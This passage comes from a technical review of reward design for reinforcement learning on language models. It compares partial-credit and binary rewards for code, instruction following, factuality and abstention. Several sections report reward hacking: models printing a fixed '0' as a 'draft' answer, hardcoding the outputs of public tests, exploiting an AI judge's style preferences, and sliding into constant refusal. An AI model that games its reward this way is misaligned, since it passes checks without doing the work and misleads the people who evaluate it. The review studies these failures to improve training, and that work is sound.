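To test the method, three people estimated how many out of ten users would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with a single correct answer, it stayed at about 0.80. The largest gain was on data unlike the training set, from 0.38 to 0.49, but it was measured on only 50 pairs. Another limitation is that ten samples from one model reflect that model's uncertainty, which may differ from how much people disagree.

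A margin of this kind reflects agreement, so the spelling correction would get as large a margin as the corrected dose. For evenly split pairs, a margin of 0 gives the plain loss, which still pushes the two rewards apart in favour of the answer the original rater chose, whereas a soft label of 0.5 pulls them together.

Whether to let raters choose a tie is a separate decision. *HelpSteer2-Preference* did not offer that option, to discourage noncommittal ratings and make raters look for small differences. Raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness rating. But the researchers then discarded the 22% of pairs whose grades averaged about zero. This filter helped raise agreement between raters from 0.49 to 0.88 on weighted kappa, although dropping the pairs people disagree about is bound to raise agreement. Such filters tend to discard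 more pairs over time. *Llama 2* reports that near-ties became much more common as the model improved, since raters increasingly had to choose between two good answers.

Forcing a choice makes sense when a careful rater could find a real difference, especially if several people judge each pair and the dataset keeps their grades. A tie is the better label when the answers differ only in ways that should not matter. If one painkiller answer is twice as long as another but gives the same advice equally clearly, a tie trains the reward model not to reward length. A forced choice would record the rater's taste, which a policy could later exploit. In the simulations by Sun and colleagues, forced choices between similar answers to the same prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model.

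An average of zero can also come from strong disagreement, however. Two raters who prefer opposite answers produce that average whether they each find their choice slightly better or much better. If the preferences are slight, the pair can go into training as a tie. If they are strong, one rater may have favoured the complete answer and the other the one with the safe dose, and the developer needs to decide which quality comes first before using either rating.

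## Deciding whether reinforcement learning should pay for partial success

A developer who trains a policy by reinforcement learning has to decide whether a partly correct output should receive any reward. The case for partial credit is clearest on hard prompts. If none of eight sampled answers is fully correct, they all get 0 under a binary reward and the policy learns nothing from them. If seven of the eight are half right and get 0.5, GRPO gives those seven an advantage of +0.38 and the one complete failure −2.65, which moves the policy away from entirely wrong answers.

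The policy also moves towards half-right answers. Once all eight answers in a group are half right, their rewards are equal again and learning stops until the policy samples a fully correct answer, which would get an advantage of +2.65. But if the move towards half-right answers has cut the chance of a fully correct one from 5% to 0.1%, the share of groups of eight that contain one falls from about a third to under 1%.

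Partial credit can help or harm, depending on whether learning to give partly correct answers makes fully correct ones more or less common.

### Why a common, mediocre answer can win

Shang and colleagues prove that the harm can be severe. They consider a policy that answers a single prompt by choosing from a fixed list of outputs. Each output $y$ has a score $z_y$, and its probability $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{z_y}$. If training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward $V$, each score changes at the rate

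$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big), \qquad V = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y).$$

The difference $r(y)-V$ is largest for the best output, but the factor $\pi(y)$ is larger for common outputs. In the paper's example, an excellent output gets a reward of 1, a mediocre one gets 0.8 and three bad ones get −1 each. With the starting probabilities below, $V$ is exactly 0.

| Output | Reward | Starting probability | Rate of change of score |
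|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | +0.05 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 50% | +0.40 |
| Each bad output | −1 | 15% | −0.15 |

The mediocre output's score rises eight times as fast as the excellent one's. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the excellent output becomes less likely at first, even though it has the highest reward. If the mediocre output's reward is −1 instead, $V$ is −0.9, and only the excellent output's score rises.

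Simulations showed the same pattern. When the mediocre output earned a reward of 0.8, the policy first concentrated on it and stalled, for longer if the excellent output was rarer at the start. When the mediocre output earned −1, the policy moved directly to the excellent output.

The theorem bounds the delay. Let $p$ be the starting probability of the excellent output, and let the target be an expected reward above what the mediocre output earns. Training takes at least a constant times $p^{-14/13}$ to reach the target with partial credit, and at most a constant times $p^{-1}$ without it. The difference grows without limit as $p$ shrinks, so the stall can be arbitrarily long. The ratio between the two bounds grows slowly, though. Making the excellent output a million times rarer multiplies the ratio by only about 2.9. The real slowdown could be larger, since these are only bounds.

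The proof also assumes an extreme starting point. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the mediocre output must start with a probability of at least 92% and the excellent one with a probability of less than about one in a million. The simulations suggest that stalling also happens under much milder conditions, but the theorem does not cover those conditions.

A more important assumption is that raising one output's score does not change the others. In a language model, reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of similar ones. Shang and colleagues extend the analysis to such cases. If reinforcing the mediocre output also raises the excellent one's score, partial credit need not hinder learning the excellent output. When the two are very similar, the policy may need partial credit to reach the excellent output at all. If reinforcing the mediocre output instead lowers the excellent one's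 score, the policy may never reach the excellent output.

Razin and colleagues showed that low reward variance slows training. Partial credit raises the starting variance from 0.19 to 0.82, but the variance collapses during training as the policy settles on the mediocre output, so the starting variance does not reveal the problem.

### Two instructions at once

Shang and colleagues also tested partial credit on real language models. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same two instructions to each, such as to start the response with a verb. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, using 96 samples per prompt and no KL penalty. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the response followed, so success on one could make up for failure on the other, as in a rubric's weighted sum. The other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

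When the starting model followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the binary reward could lead it to learn both. When it followed the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work. Two other small models, one from Meta's Llama family and one from the OLMo family, showed the same pattern.

However, in the setting that the researchers highlight, the binary reward succeeded in about half of the runs, and in the rest the policy learned neither instruction. Success depended on sampling enough fully correct responses early on. With some other pairs of instructions, partial credit taught both quickly even though one started out much easier, and the binary reward sometimes failed. Those failures usually happened when the starting model almost never followed both instructions. The researchers chose pairs that illustrated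 each kind of result, so the experiment does not show how common each one is.

A difference in difficulty alone therefore does not predict a stall. Suppose a model follows instruction A in 60% of responses and B in 2%, independently, so that 1.2% of responses follow both. If partial credit raises A to 100% and leaves B at 2%, full success rises to 2%. But if the model learns to follow A through a style of response that rarely follows B, and B falls to 0.1%, full success falls to 0.1%, a twelfth of its original rate.

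### Which reward-model errors matter

If a low reward for a mediocre output can speed up training, then some of a reward model's errors are harmless or even useful. Ranking accuracy, the usual test, counts every wrongly ordered pair as an error. Shang and colleagues propose a harm-aware accuracy that forgives the error if the worse answer scores below the policy's average reward for that prompt. For a better answer $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, the reward model passes if

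$$r(y^-) < \max\{\,r(y^+),\ \bar V\,\},$$

where $\bar V$ is the average reward of a sample of the policy's answers. If the painkiller answer with the dangerous dose scores 0.3, its corrected version scores 0.2 and the policy's answers average 0.6, the ranking is wrong, but training discourages the dangerous answer anyway.

The researchers trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as a proxy for the true quality of the answers. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted policy improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its rank correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. One possible reason is that the measure doesn't account for harm to good answers. In the painkiller example, training discourages the corrected answer too, but the case still counts as a success under harm-aware accuracy.

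A reward model's accuracy on the prompts used for training predicted improvement much better than its accuracy on RewardBench2, a public benchmark. A developer should therefore test a reward model on the training prompts, but a short trial run with each of the best candidates is safer than relying on any accuracy score.

### Paying for the share of tests passed

Programming is a natural place to try partial credit because developers already check programs with unit tests, each of which compares the program's output on one input with the right answer. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a reward equal to the share of tests passed with a reward of 1 for passing them all. The experiments used three models and two algorithms, GRPO and RLOO. Unlike GRPO, RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation. The table gives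 the percentage of 403 test problems that each model solved in one try and in at least one of 16 tries.

| Model and algorithm | One try, all tests | One try, share of tests | 16 tries, all tests | 16 tries, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
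| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one try, the rewards did about equally well except on Qwen3-4B, where the binary reward was ahead. With 16 tries, the binary reward was ahead by about two points in every comparison. Two points is eight problems, so any one of these differences could be due to chance. Together, though, they make it unlikely that partial credit improved final performance.

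It did speed up early training with GRPO. Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) reports a similar trade-off. When the reward was based on the share of tests passed, training was faster and discarded a third as much data, but the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems.

Li and colleagues then looked for the reason. They ruled out a shortage of distinct rewards, since 77.5% of the groups that were not completely tied contained at least three different rewards. They next took 392 problems for which no sampled program passed every test and made one small update based on the partial rewards. On average, the update hardly raised the probability of a known correct program. The same kind of update clearly helped when they added a correct program to the group.

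The updates were weak because the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. One problem asked, for each cell in a grid, for the product of all the other numbers modulo 12345. A program that multiplied everything together and then divided passed 84% of the tests, but ran out of time when the numbers grew too large. Another program used a better approach but passed fewer tests because of a small logical error. Partial credit therefore reinforced an approach that could not solve the problem and discouraged a program that needed only a small fix.

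An AI judge sorted the failed programs into near misses and wrong approaches. Of the 318 problems with both kinds, 116 had a wrong approach that passed more tests than the best near miss. On 225 of the 392 problems, training reinforced at least one wrong approach and discouraged at least one near miss. Li and colleagues tried to remedy this by giving harder tests more weight but got no clear gain, even though *Beyond Binary* (2026) finds that partial success in code comes disproportionately from tests that are already easy.

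### When the starting model never succeeds

Partial credit is most valuable when a model fails every attempt, because a binary reward then scores all the attempts the same. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming puzzles adapted from Manufactoria, a game about building robot-sorting factories. They invented a programming language for the puzzles, so the model could not have seen their solutions. At the start, the model solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 tries at each.

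The binary reward alone produced no progress. With only a partial reward for the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no complete solutions. When training started with the partial reward and then switched to the binary one, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps after the switch. Its success rate then rose suddenly, and it eventually solved nearly all of them.

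The first phase only made complete solutions common enough for some to earn the binary reward; it did not teach the model to solve the puzzles. Each step used 768 sampled programs, so even a 0.5% success rate would supply about four correct ones.

Li and colleagues tried the same kind of switch a third of the way through training, and the model solved 40.6% of problems in one try, the same as when they used the binary reward throughout. This is most likely because their models could already solve many of the training problems, and so could earn the binary reward from the start. Also, the puzzles in Sun and colleagues' experiment all came from one family, so a strategy discovered on one could help solve the others.

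Starting with partial credit does not always lead to complete solutions, however. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. Training on easier puzzles first can be an alternative, but only if they require similar skills. In one case where the target puzzles involved finding patterns, practice on puzzles about matching patterns prepared the model for them, while practice on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

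Large programming tasks give another reason to use more than a single pass-or-fail result. *Zero2Repo* (2026) tests AI agents on building whole software projects, and an agent can fail a task after passing 387 of 388 tests. Of 172 unsuccessful runs, 51 produced no complete test result. A binary reward gives the same score to a project with one missed rule and a project that the agent never submitted, although they need different remedies.

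### Credit that is too easy to earn

Rewarding a model for something that does not require progress on the task is riskier than rewarding it for passing tests. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained models to write in less common programming languages. In one experiment with Qwen3-4B and Lua, a program earned 1 for passing all the tests and 0.2 for running without errors but giving wrong output. The partial reward seems reasonable, since a model that barely knows a language has to learn to write programs that run.

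The model instead learned to write programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", often describing them as a "draft" answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved after training.

| Reward | New problems like those in training | Problems from LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| All tests only | 24.8 | 23.0 |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 13.3 | 18.6 |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 15.6 | 20.2 |

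The first column is the stronger evidence. On LiveCodeBench, two other runs with the binary reward scored 19.9 and 21.6, so part of that gap could be chance. The untrained model scored 11, which means the models trained with partial credit still learned some Lua.

A partial reward of 0.2 can do this much damage because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. If one program in a group of eight prints "0" and the other seven crash, the one that prints "0" gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a perfect program would get in its place. Lowering the partial reward to 0.02 would not change that advantage.

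When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues rewarded programs for passing only the public tests, models wrote the expected outputs for those tests directly into their programs. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) rewards partial success even more generously. A program earns 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error and 0.6 if it also prints anything, while passing tests earns the remaining 0.4. A program that only prints "0" would earn 0.6, so a model could again earn reward without solving the problem.

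Graded rewards can work well when no such shortcut exists. In *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a policy reads a passage and reasons about what the next word might be. A second, frozen model sees only this reasoning, and the reward is the probability it gives to the word that actually came next. If the passage is about Mary, who works in a hospital, "nurse" and "doctor" are both sensible, so reasoning that points to medical jobs earns some credit even if it doesn't settle on one word. In the binary version, the policy has to name one word and earns 1 only if that word is correct.

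Averaged over ten reasoning benchmarks, the Qwen model scored 69.7% before training, 69.7% after training with the graded reward and 66.4% after training with the binary one. The Llama model scored 67.1%, 68.2% and 61.5%. The graded reward mainly avoided the drop in scores that the binary one caused. However, the two versions also differ in what the policy has to write and in what predicts the word, so the type of reward may not explain the whole gap. Shen and colleagues note that graded rewards need not always do better.

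There are two plausible reasons why the graded reward worked here and failed for Lua. First, a fixed phrase is unlikely to earn much across thousands of different passages, so the policy has to use the passage to raise its reward. Second, partial credit in *BOW* makes up for a binary reward that marks reasonable answers such as "doctor" as wrong, whereas a Lua program that prints "0" really is wrong.

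### A procedure for choosing the reward

The decision depends first on how useful a partly correct output is to its user. A summary that omits a minor point is still useful, so it should earn partial credit even if that slows training. A program that corrupts one file in a hundred may be useless, and some developers use binary rewards for factual answers, where one false claim can do harm. The rest of the procedure applies when only full success counts and partial credit is a way to reach it.

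The developer should sample the starting model many times on a few hundred training prompts and record how often it succeeds fully, partly and not at all. These rates should be kept separate for each prompt, because an average of 5% could mean that the model sometimes solves every problem or that it always solves a few easy ones. The chance that a group contains a full success depends on the group's size:

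| Chance of full success per sample | Groups of 16 with a full success | Groups of 64 with a full success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6% |

When 5% of attempts fully succeed, a binary reward already provides plenty of signal. At 1%, sampling larger groups of attempts may be safer than giving partial credit, although it takes more compute. Partial credit is worth considering when full success is so rare that neither larger groups nor easier related problems supply enough successful examples.

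Next, the developer should check whether partial success leads towards full success. An expert or a strong AI judge can sort a few hundred failed outputs into near misses and dead ends, as Li and colleagues did. If dead ends often earn more than near misses, the reward needs a better measure of progress. In mathematics, for example, it might measure progress along a solution instead of superficial resemblance to one. If the task has several requirements, the developer can also check whether outputs that meet an easy requirement are less likely than others to meet a hard one.

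It also helps to check whether trivial outputs earn partial credit. An empty program, a fixed string and a copy of the public tests take minutes to try. If any of them earns more than a typical genuine attempt, the policy will probably learn to produce it.

A plot of the total reward during training can hide a failure, so each component needs its own curve. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues saw the reward for code that runs rise faster than the reward for code that passes the tests. The clearest warning is partial success that keeps rising while full success stays flat or falls. Another is a growing share of groups in which every output earns the same partial reward, since the policy may have stopped improving at that level.

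Once full successes appear regularly, the developer can remove partial credit. In Sun and colleagues' successful experiment, a success rate below 1% was enough, but the model then needed hundreds of steps to improve visibly. A flat curve soon after the switch is therefore not a reason to give up. If the first phase has produced no full successes, switching to a binary reward will bring back the original problem, and the developer needs easier prompts or a stronger starting model.

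The switch need not happen for every prompt at once. Shang and colleagues suggest studying rewards that vary between prompts and over the course of training. A simple version would give partial credit only when no output in a group is fully correct, so hard prompts would still provide a signal. This rule could still push the policy towards mediocre outputs on the hardest prompts, so a developer should compare it with a binary reward in a short run before relying on it.

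## Rewarding answers that mix true claims, false claims and admissions of ignorance

For a long factual answer, the natural unit of partial credit is the claim. A claim-level reward works like FActScore: a search finds evidence for each claim, and the reward is the share of claims with support. VeriScore, a later version that researchers have often used for training, extracts only claims that someone could check. As a benchmark, it also takes account of how much the answer covers. If $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims have support, the score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

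$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $K$ is a typical number of claims for that kind of question.

These checks are wrong more often when they reject a claim than when they accept one. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two people label 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. One reason is that VeriScore counts a true claim as false if its search finds no evidence for it. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered measured precision by about 20 points, a bigger change than any of the five training methods in the study produced. A reward built on such checks will discourage models from stating some true but obscure facts.

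### Padding and retreat

Besides padding an answer with irrelevant truths, a policy can raise its share of supported claims by retreating to claims so general that they are hard to get wrong. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports both problems. Rewarding precision tends to make answers shorter and less detailed, and one attempt to prevent this produced a detailed, precise answer that had little to do with the question. Its reward therefore has three terms:

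$$r = \frac{S}{1+T} + \lambda_1 \log(1+S) + \lambda_2 J,$$

where $J$ is an AI judge's score for relevance and the two $\lambda$s are weights. The table shows how the first term, the plain share and an all-or-nothing rule would score versions of the painkiller answer, counting the imprecise claim as wrong.

| Version | Share supported | $S/(1+T)$ | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 8 of 10 claims right | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0 |
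| Ten trivial truths added | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Two faulty claims deleted | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Two faulty claims corrected | 1 | 0.91 | 1 |
| One trivial truth and nothing else | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

Adding 1 to the denominator discourages the one-line answer but still rewards padding. The all-or-nothing rule doesn't reward padding, but it gives the one-line answer full marks. None of the three rules gives much reason to correct the maximum dose instead of deleting it.

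Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They found that the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, because the relevance term had little influence. About 36% of the trained model's biographies contained such claims, no more than with the other methods that produced long answers. The study therefore shows that padding raises the reward, but not that training increased padding. The run also used only a tenth of the original number of training steps.

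*Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, tries to remove the incentive by grouping repeated claims and counting each group once, weighted by importance. The weight is meant to reflect importance, but it measures prominence, because it depends on how closely the claim matches the answer's own sentences. A brief mention of a dangerous dose could therefore still count for little.

### The Binary RAR experiment

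Chen and colleagues replaced the claim-level score with a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each prompt by searching for the content of a reference answer. During training, a retrieval program picked the eight most relevant passages for each new answer, and an AI judge (Qwen3-32B) checked the whole answer against them. The reward was 0 if anything in the answer contradicted the passages and 1 otherwise, even if the answer left something out.

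The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The first column is the percentage of claims in long answers that lack support, and the second is the percentage of short questions answered wrongly. AlpacaEval measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to a competitor's, with a correction for length.

| Training | Unsupported claims | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten general benchmarks |
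|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on more and less factual answers | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, overall quality grade | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

In long answers, the binary reward reduced unsupported claims slightly more than VeriScore did, and it avoided almost all of VeriScore's drop in AlpacaEval scores. On Qwen3-4B, the binary reward lowered the rate of unsupported claims from 66.2% to 37.7%, while VeriScore lowered it to 46.9%. The AlpacaEval score rose from 41.7 to 43.0 with the binary reward and fell to 38.4 with VeriScore.

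The shorter answers kept most of the correct content. The 8B model's average biography fell from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The number of unsupported claims fell by about 16, to five. Deleting claims at random would have removed more than half of the correct ones, so this is good evidence that the model had learned which of its claims were doubtful.

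The test also favoured VeriScore in one respect, because it measured the share of supported claims, which is much closer to what VeriScore rewards than to what Binary RAR rewards.

### Was it the binary scale?

The two rewards differ in what they check as well as in their scales. VeriScore checks whether the passages support each claim, while Binary RAR checks whether the answer as a whole contradicts them. Suppose the painkiller leaflet sets a minimum gap of four hours between doses. The phrase "after a few hours" doesn't contradict that, but a strict judge could find it unsupported. A false claim about something the passages never mention would fail the support check but pass the contradiction check.

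Chen and colleagues tested three rewards that lie between the two:

| Reward | Scale | What the judge reads | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Graded | Single claims | Support | Much worse on AlpacaEval |
| VeriScore, cut-off at 0.5 | Binary | Single claims | Support | Still sensitive to style, with lower general quality |
| Conflict-only VeriScore | Graded | Single claims | Contradiction | True but less relevant claims, worse on AlpacaEval |
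| Rating from 0 to 10 | Graded | Whole answer | Contradiction | Policy exploited the judge's preference for certain styles |
| Binary RAR | Binary | Whole answer | Contradiction | AlpacaEval almost unchanged |

Neither a binary scale nor checking for contradictions was enough on its own. But the binary variant used a very lenient cut-off of 0.5, which would give the painkiller answer the same reward as a perfect one, so its result is weak evidence about strict binary rewards. A fairer test would give a reward of 1 only when every extracted claim had support, and none of the three variants did this.

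The 0–10 rating is also a poor test of partial credit, because the instructions defined it as the judge's confidence about whether the answer contained an error. A score of 5 meant the evidence was unclear, and 8 to 10 meant the judge was very confident there was no error. An answer with one obvious mistake among twenty claims should therefore score 3 or 4, although 95% of it is right. The policy may have learned to make errors harder to notice.

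Chen and colleagues also trained with VeriScore for only 1,000 steps, instead of their usual 2,000, to limit the damage to other abilities. With more steps, VeriScore might have matched the binary reward on unsupported claims. The shorter training is less likely to explain the AlpacaEval result, since the model trained with VeriScore lost 12.5 points in half the usual number of steps.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) later found almost no difference between the two rewards. In *Only Say What You Know*, they trained five models with each, using a graded reward that included terms for detail and relevance. The two versions of each model differed by at most 0.7 points in VeriScore $F_1$ averaged over five benchmarks. Both rewards improved the two Llama models by about 4 to 7 points but hardly changed Qwen3-8B, whose precision on biographies stayed near 30%. In Chen and colleagues' experiment,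 the binary reward raised the same model's precision on biographies from 24% to 54%. Luo and colleagues may have tuned both rewards less because they used them as baselines for their own method. Even so, their results suggest that a graded reward with terms for detail and relevance can do as well as a binary one, and that the large gain from Binary RAR depends on details of the training.

### Why all-or-nothing scoring favours brevity

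Suppose each claim in an answer has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all the claims are right is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, for an answer with twenty claims and 60% for one with ten. Cutting the answer from twenty claims to ten therefore raises the expected all-or-nothing reward by two thirds, while the expected share of correct claims stays at 95%.

The incentive to delete is strongest for the most doubtful claims. Deleting a claim that is right with probability $p$ multiplies the chance of a perfect answer by $1/p$. Deleting a claim that is 50% certain doubles the expected reward, while deleting one that is 99% certain raises it by only about 1%. This fits the biographies, where the policy mostly dropped unsupported claims. But keeping even the 99% claim lowers the expected reward, so the reward alone doesn't limit how much the policy deletes.

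In Binary RAR, the KL penalty has to keep the policy from collapsing into short, uninformative answers. In one comparison, a penalty coefficient of 0.001 allowed this collapse, and the resulting answers did badly on AlpacaEval, while 0.003 prevented it. The main experiments used 0.001 for the 8B model and 0.003 for the 4B model, so a safe value for one model may be too low for another. For developers who use an all-or-nothing reward, tracking the number of correct claims per answer would reveal the collapse even as the reward rises.

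### When should a model admit that it doesn't know?

The shortest way to avoid false claims is abstention, which means saying that one does not know instead of answering. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-k$. If the policy is right with probability $p$, answering earns $p - k(1-p)$ on average. This is above 0 when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

If a correct answer scores $1$, an abstention $0$ and a wrong answer $-k$, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when confidence is above 50% for $k=1$, or above 90% for $k=9$. More generally, if correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers receive rewards $c$, $a$ and $w$, the threshold is $(a-w)/(c-w)$.

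The table compares four rewards. The TruthRL method comes from *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), and KnowRL is one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues tested.

| Reward | Correct | Abstains | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL, without its other terms | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

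A correct-only reward makes any guess at least as good as abstaining, whereas Binary RAR always gives abstaining the full reward, so an unconstrained policy could maximise its reward by never answering. The KL penalty again limits this effect. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55% of questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22% to 40%. When Chen and colleagues told it to guess anyway, it got 20.6% of all the questions right, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not erased its knowledge.

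Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents provided.

| Reward for correct, abstaining, wrong | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| 1, −1, −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| 1, −0.5, −1 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 1, 0, −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
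| 1, 0.5, −1 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The three-valued reward, which gives 0 for abstaining, halved the wrong answers compared with the binary reward in the second row and lowered accuracy by less than four points. On questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time. This is strong evidence for using a third value when the user would rather have no answer than a wrong one, though a user who only counts correct answers should prefer the binary reward.

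Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, because it gave the largest difference between the shares of correct and wrong answers (37.2 points). But that measure already counts an abstention as 0. If it counted an abstention as half a correct answer, a reward of 0.5 would score higher than a reward of 0, by 51.6 to 49.2. The value of an abstention has to be based on how much harm errors do in use.

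### How policies respond to the penalty

Training can make a model follow such a threshold more reliably than a prompt can. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and none for abstaining. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and still got more than 10% wrong.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-4B on hard maths problems with different values of $k$. With $k=0$, it got 88.6% of answers right and 11.4% wrong. With $k=1$, it got 87.6% right and 6.25% wrong, so it avoided about five errors for each correct answer it lost. With $k=10$, errors fell to 2.75%, but correct answers fell to about 63%, so compared with $k=0$ it lost roughly three correct answers for each error it avoided. That is still a good trade if an error is ten times as bad as a correct answer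 is good.

The same reward can have very different effects on different models. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite-3.3-2B abstains | Qwen3-4B abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
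| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

The thresholds probably explain much of the difference. Before training, Granite got 47% of the questions right and Qwen got 67.5%, so a threshold of 50% made abstaining the better choice on far more questions for Granite than for Qwen. The test sets had only about 100 questions, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. A developer should therefore measure a model's accuracy before choosing the abstention reward, and test several values near the intended threshold.

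### Why training can end in constant refusal

GRPO reproduces the threshold only in some groups. Suppose a group has four correct answers, three wrong ones and one abstention. With $k=1$, the mean reward is 0.125, so training discourages the abstention. With $k=3$, the mean is −0.625, so training encourages it. This matches the formula, because 57% of the attempted answers were correct, which is above the 50% threshold for $k=1$ and below the 75% threshold for $k=3$.

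In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty $k$, so the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 however small the penalty is. *KARL* (2026) finds that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions dominate the training signal for abstention. A policy that starts with many such groups can quickly learn to abstain on everything, and it can get stuck there because all its rewards are then equal. Algorithms that skip the division keep the effect of $k$, but a high penalty can still teach the model to abstain on everything. Mohamadi and colleagues used such an algorithm, and at $k=20$ their model abstained on every logic puzzle.

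A model that abstains too often early in training can recover. With $k=10$, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles at step 80 but on only 10% by step 300, while still abstaining on more than 95% of the hard ones. Amatya and colleagues found that KnowRL collapsed into refusals when they skipped its initial fine-tuning stage or used the learning rate in its published code.

The opposite failure occurs when the starting model almost never abstains. On maths problems, Granite abstained in 0.03% of cases before reinforcement learning and 0% afterwards, because it produced almost no abstentions to reward. Fine-tuning it first on data in which 30% of the answers were "I don't know" solved this but reduced accuracy.

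Some newer methods make the abstention reward depend on the question. *TIAR* (2026) sets it to $1-2p$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on that question, so abstaining earns 1 on an impossible question and −1 on a trivial one. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a base abstention reward of 1 minus the estimated chance of success. These rewards strengthen the signal on very easy and very hard questions, but they don't change the success rate above which answering earns more than abstaining. In *TIAR*, answering earns $2p-1$ on average, which is more than $1-2p$ when $p$ is above 50%, the same threshold as in TruthRL. A developer who wants the model to answer only when it is more than 90% confident still has to raise the penalty for errors.

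### Rewarding stated confidence

A policy can also answer and state how confident it is, which lets each user choose a threshold later. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$r = z - (q-z)^2.$$

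The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. A correct answer with 90% confidence earns a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.01 at 10%.

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. The policy therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence truthfully. A penalty based on logarithmic loss, which grows without limit for confident errors, lacks this property. If the policy's answer has a 50% chance of being right and it states its confidence truthfully, it earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. The policy would earn more from the deliberately wrong answer whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

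The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that were missing some of the relevant paragraphs. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Trained on | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
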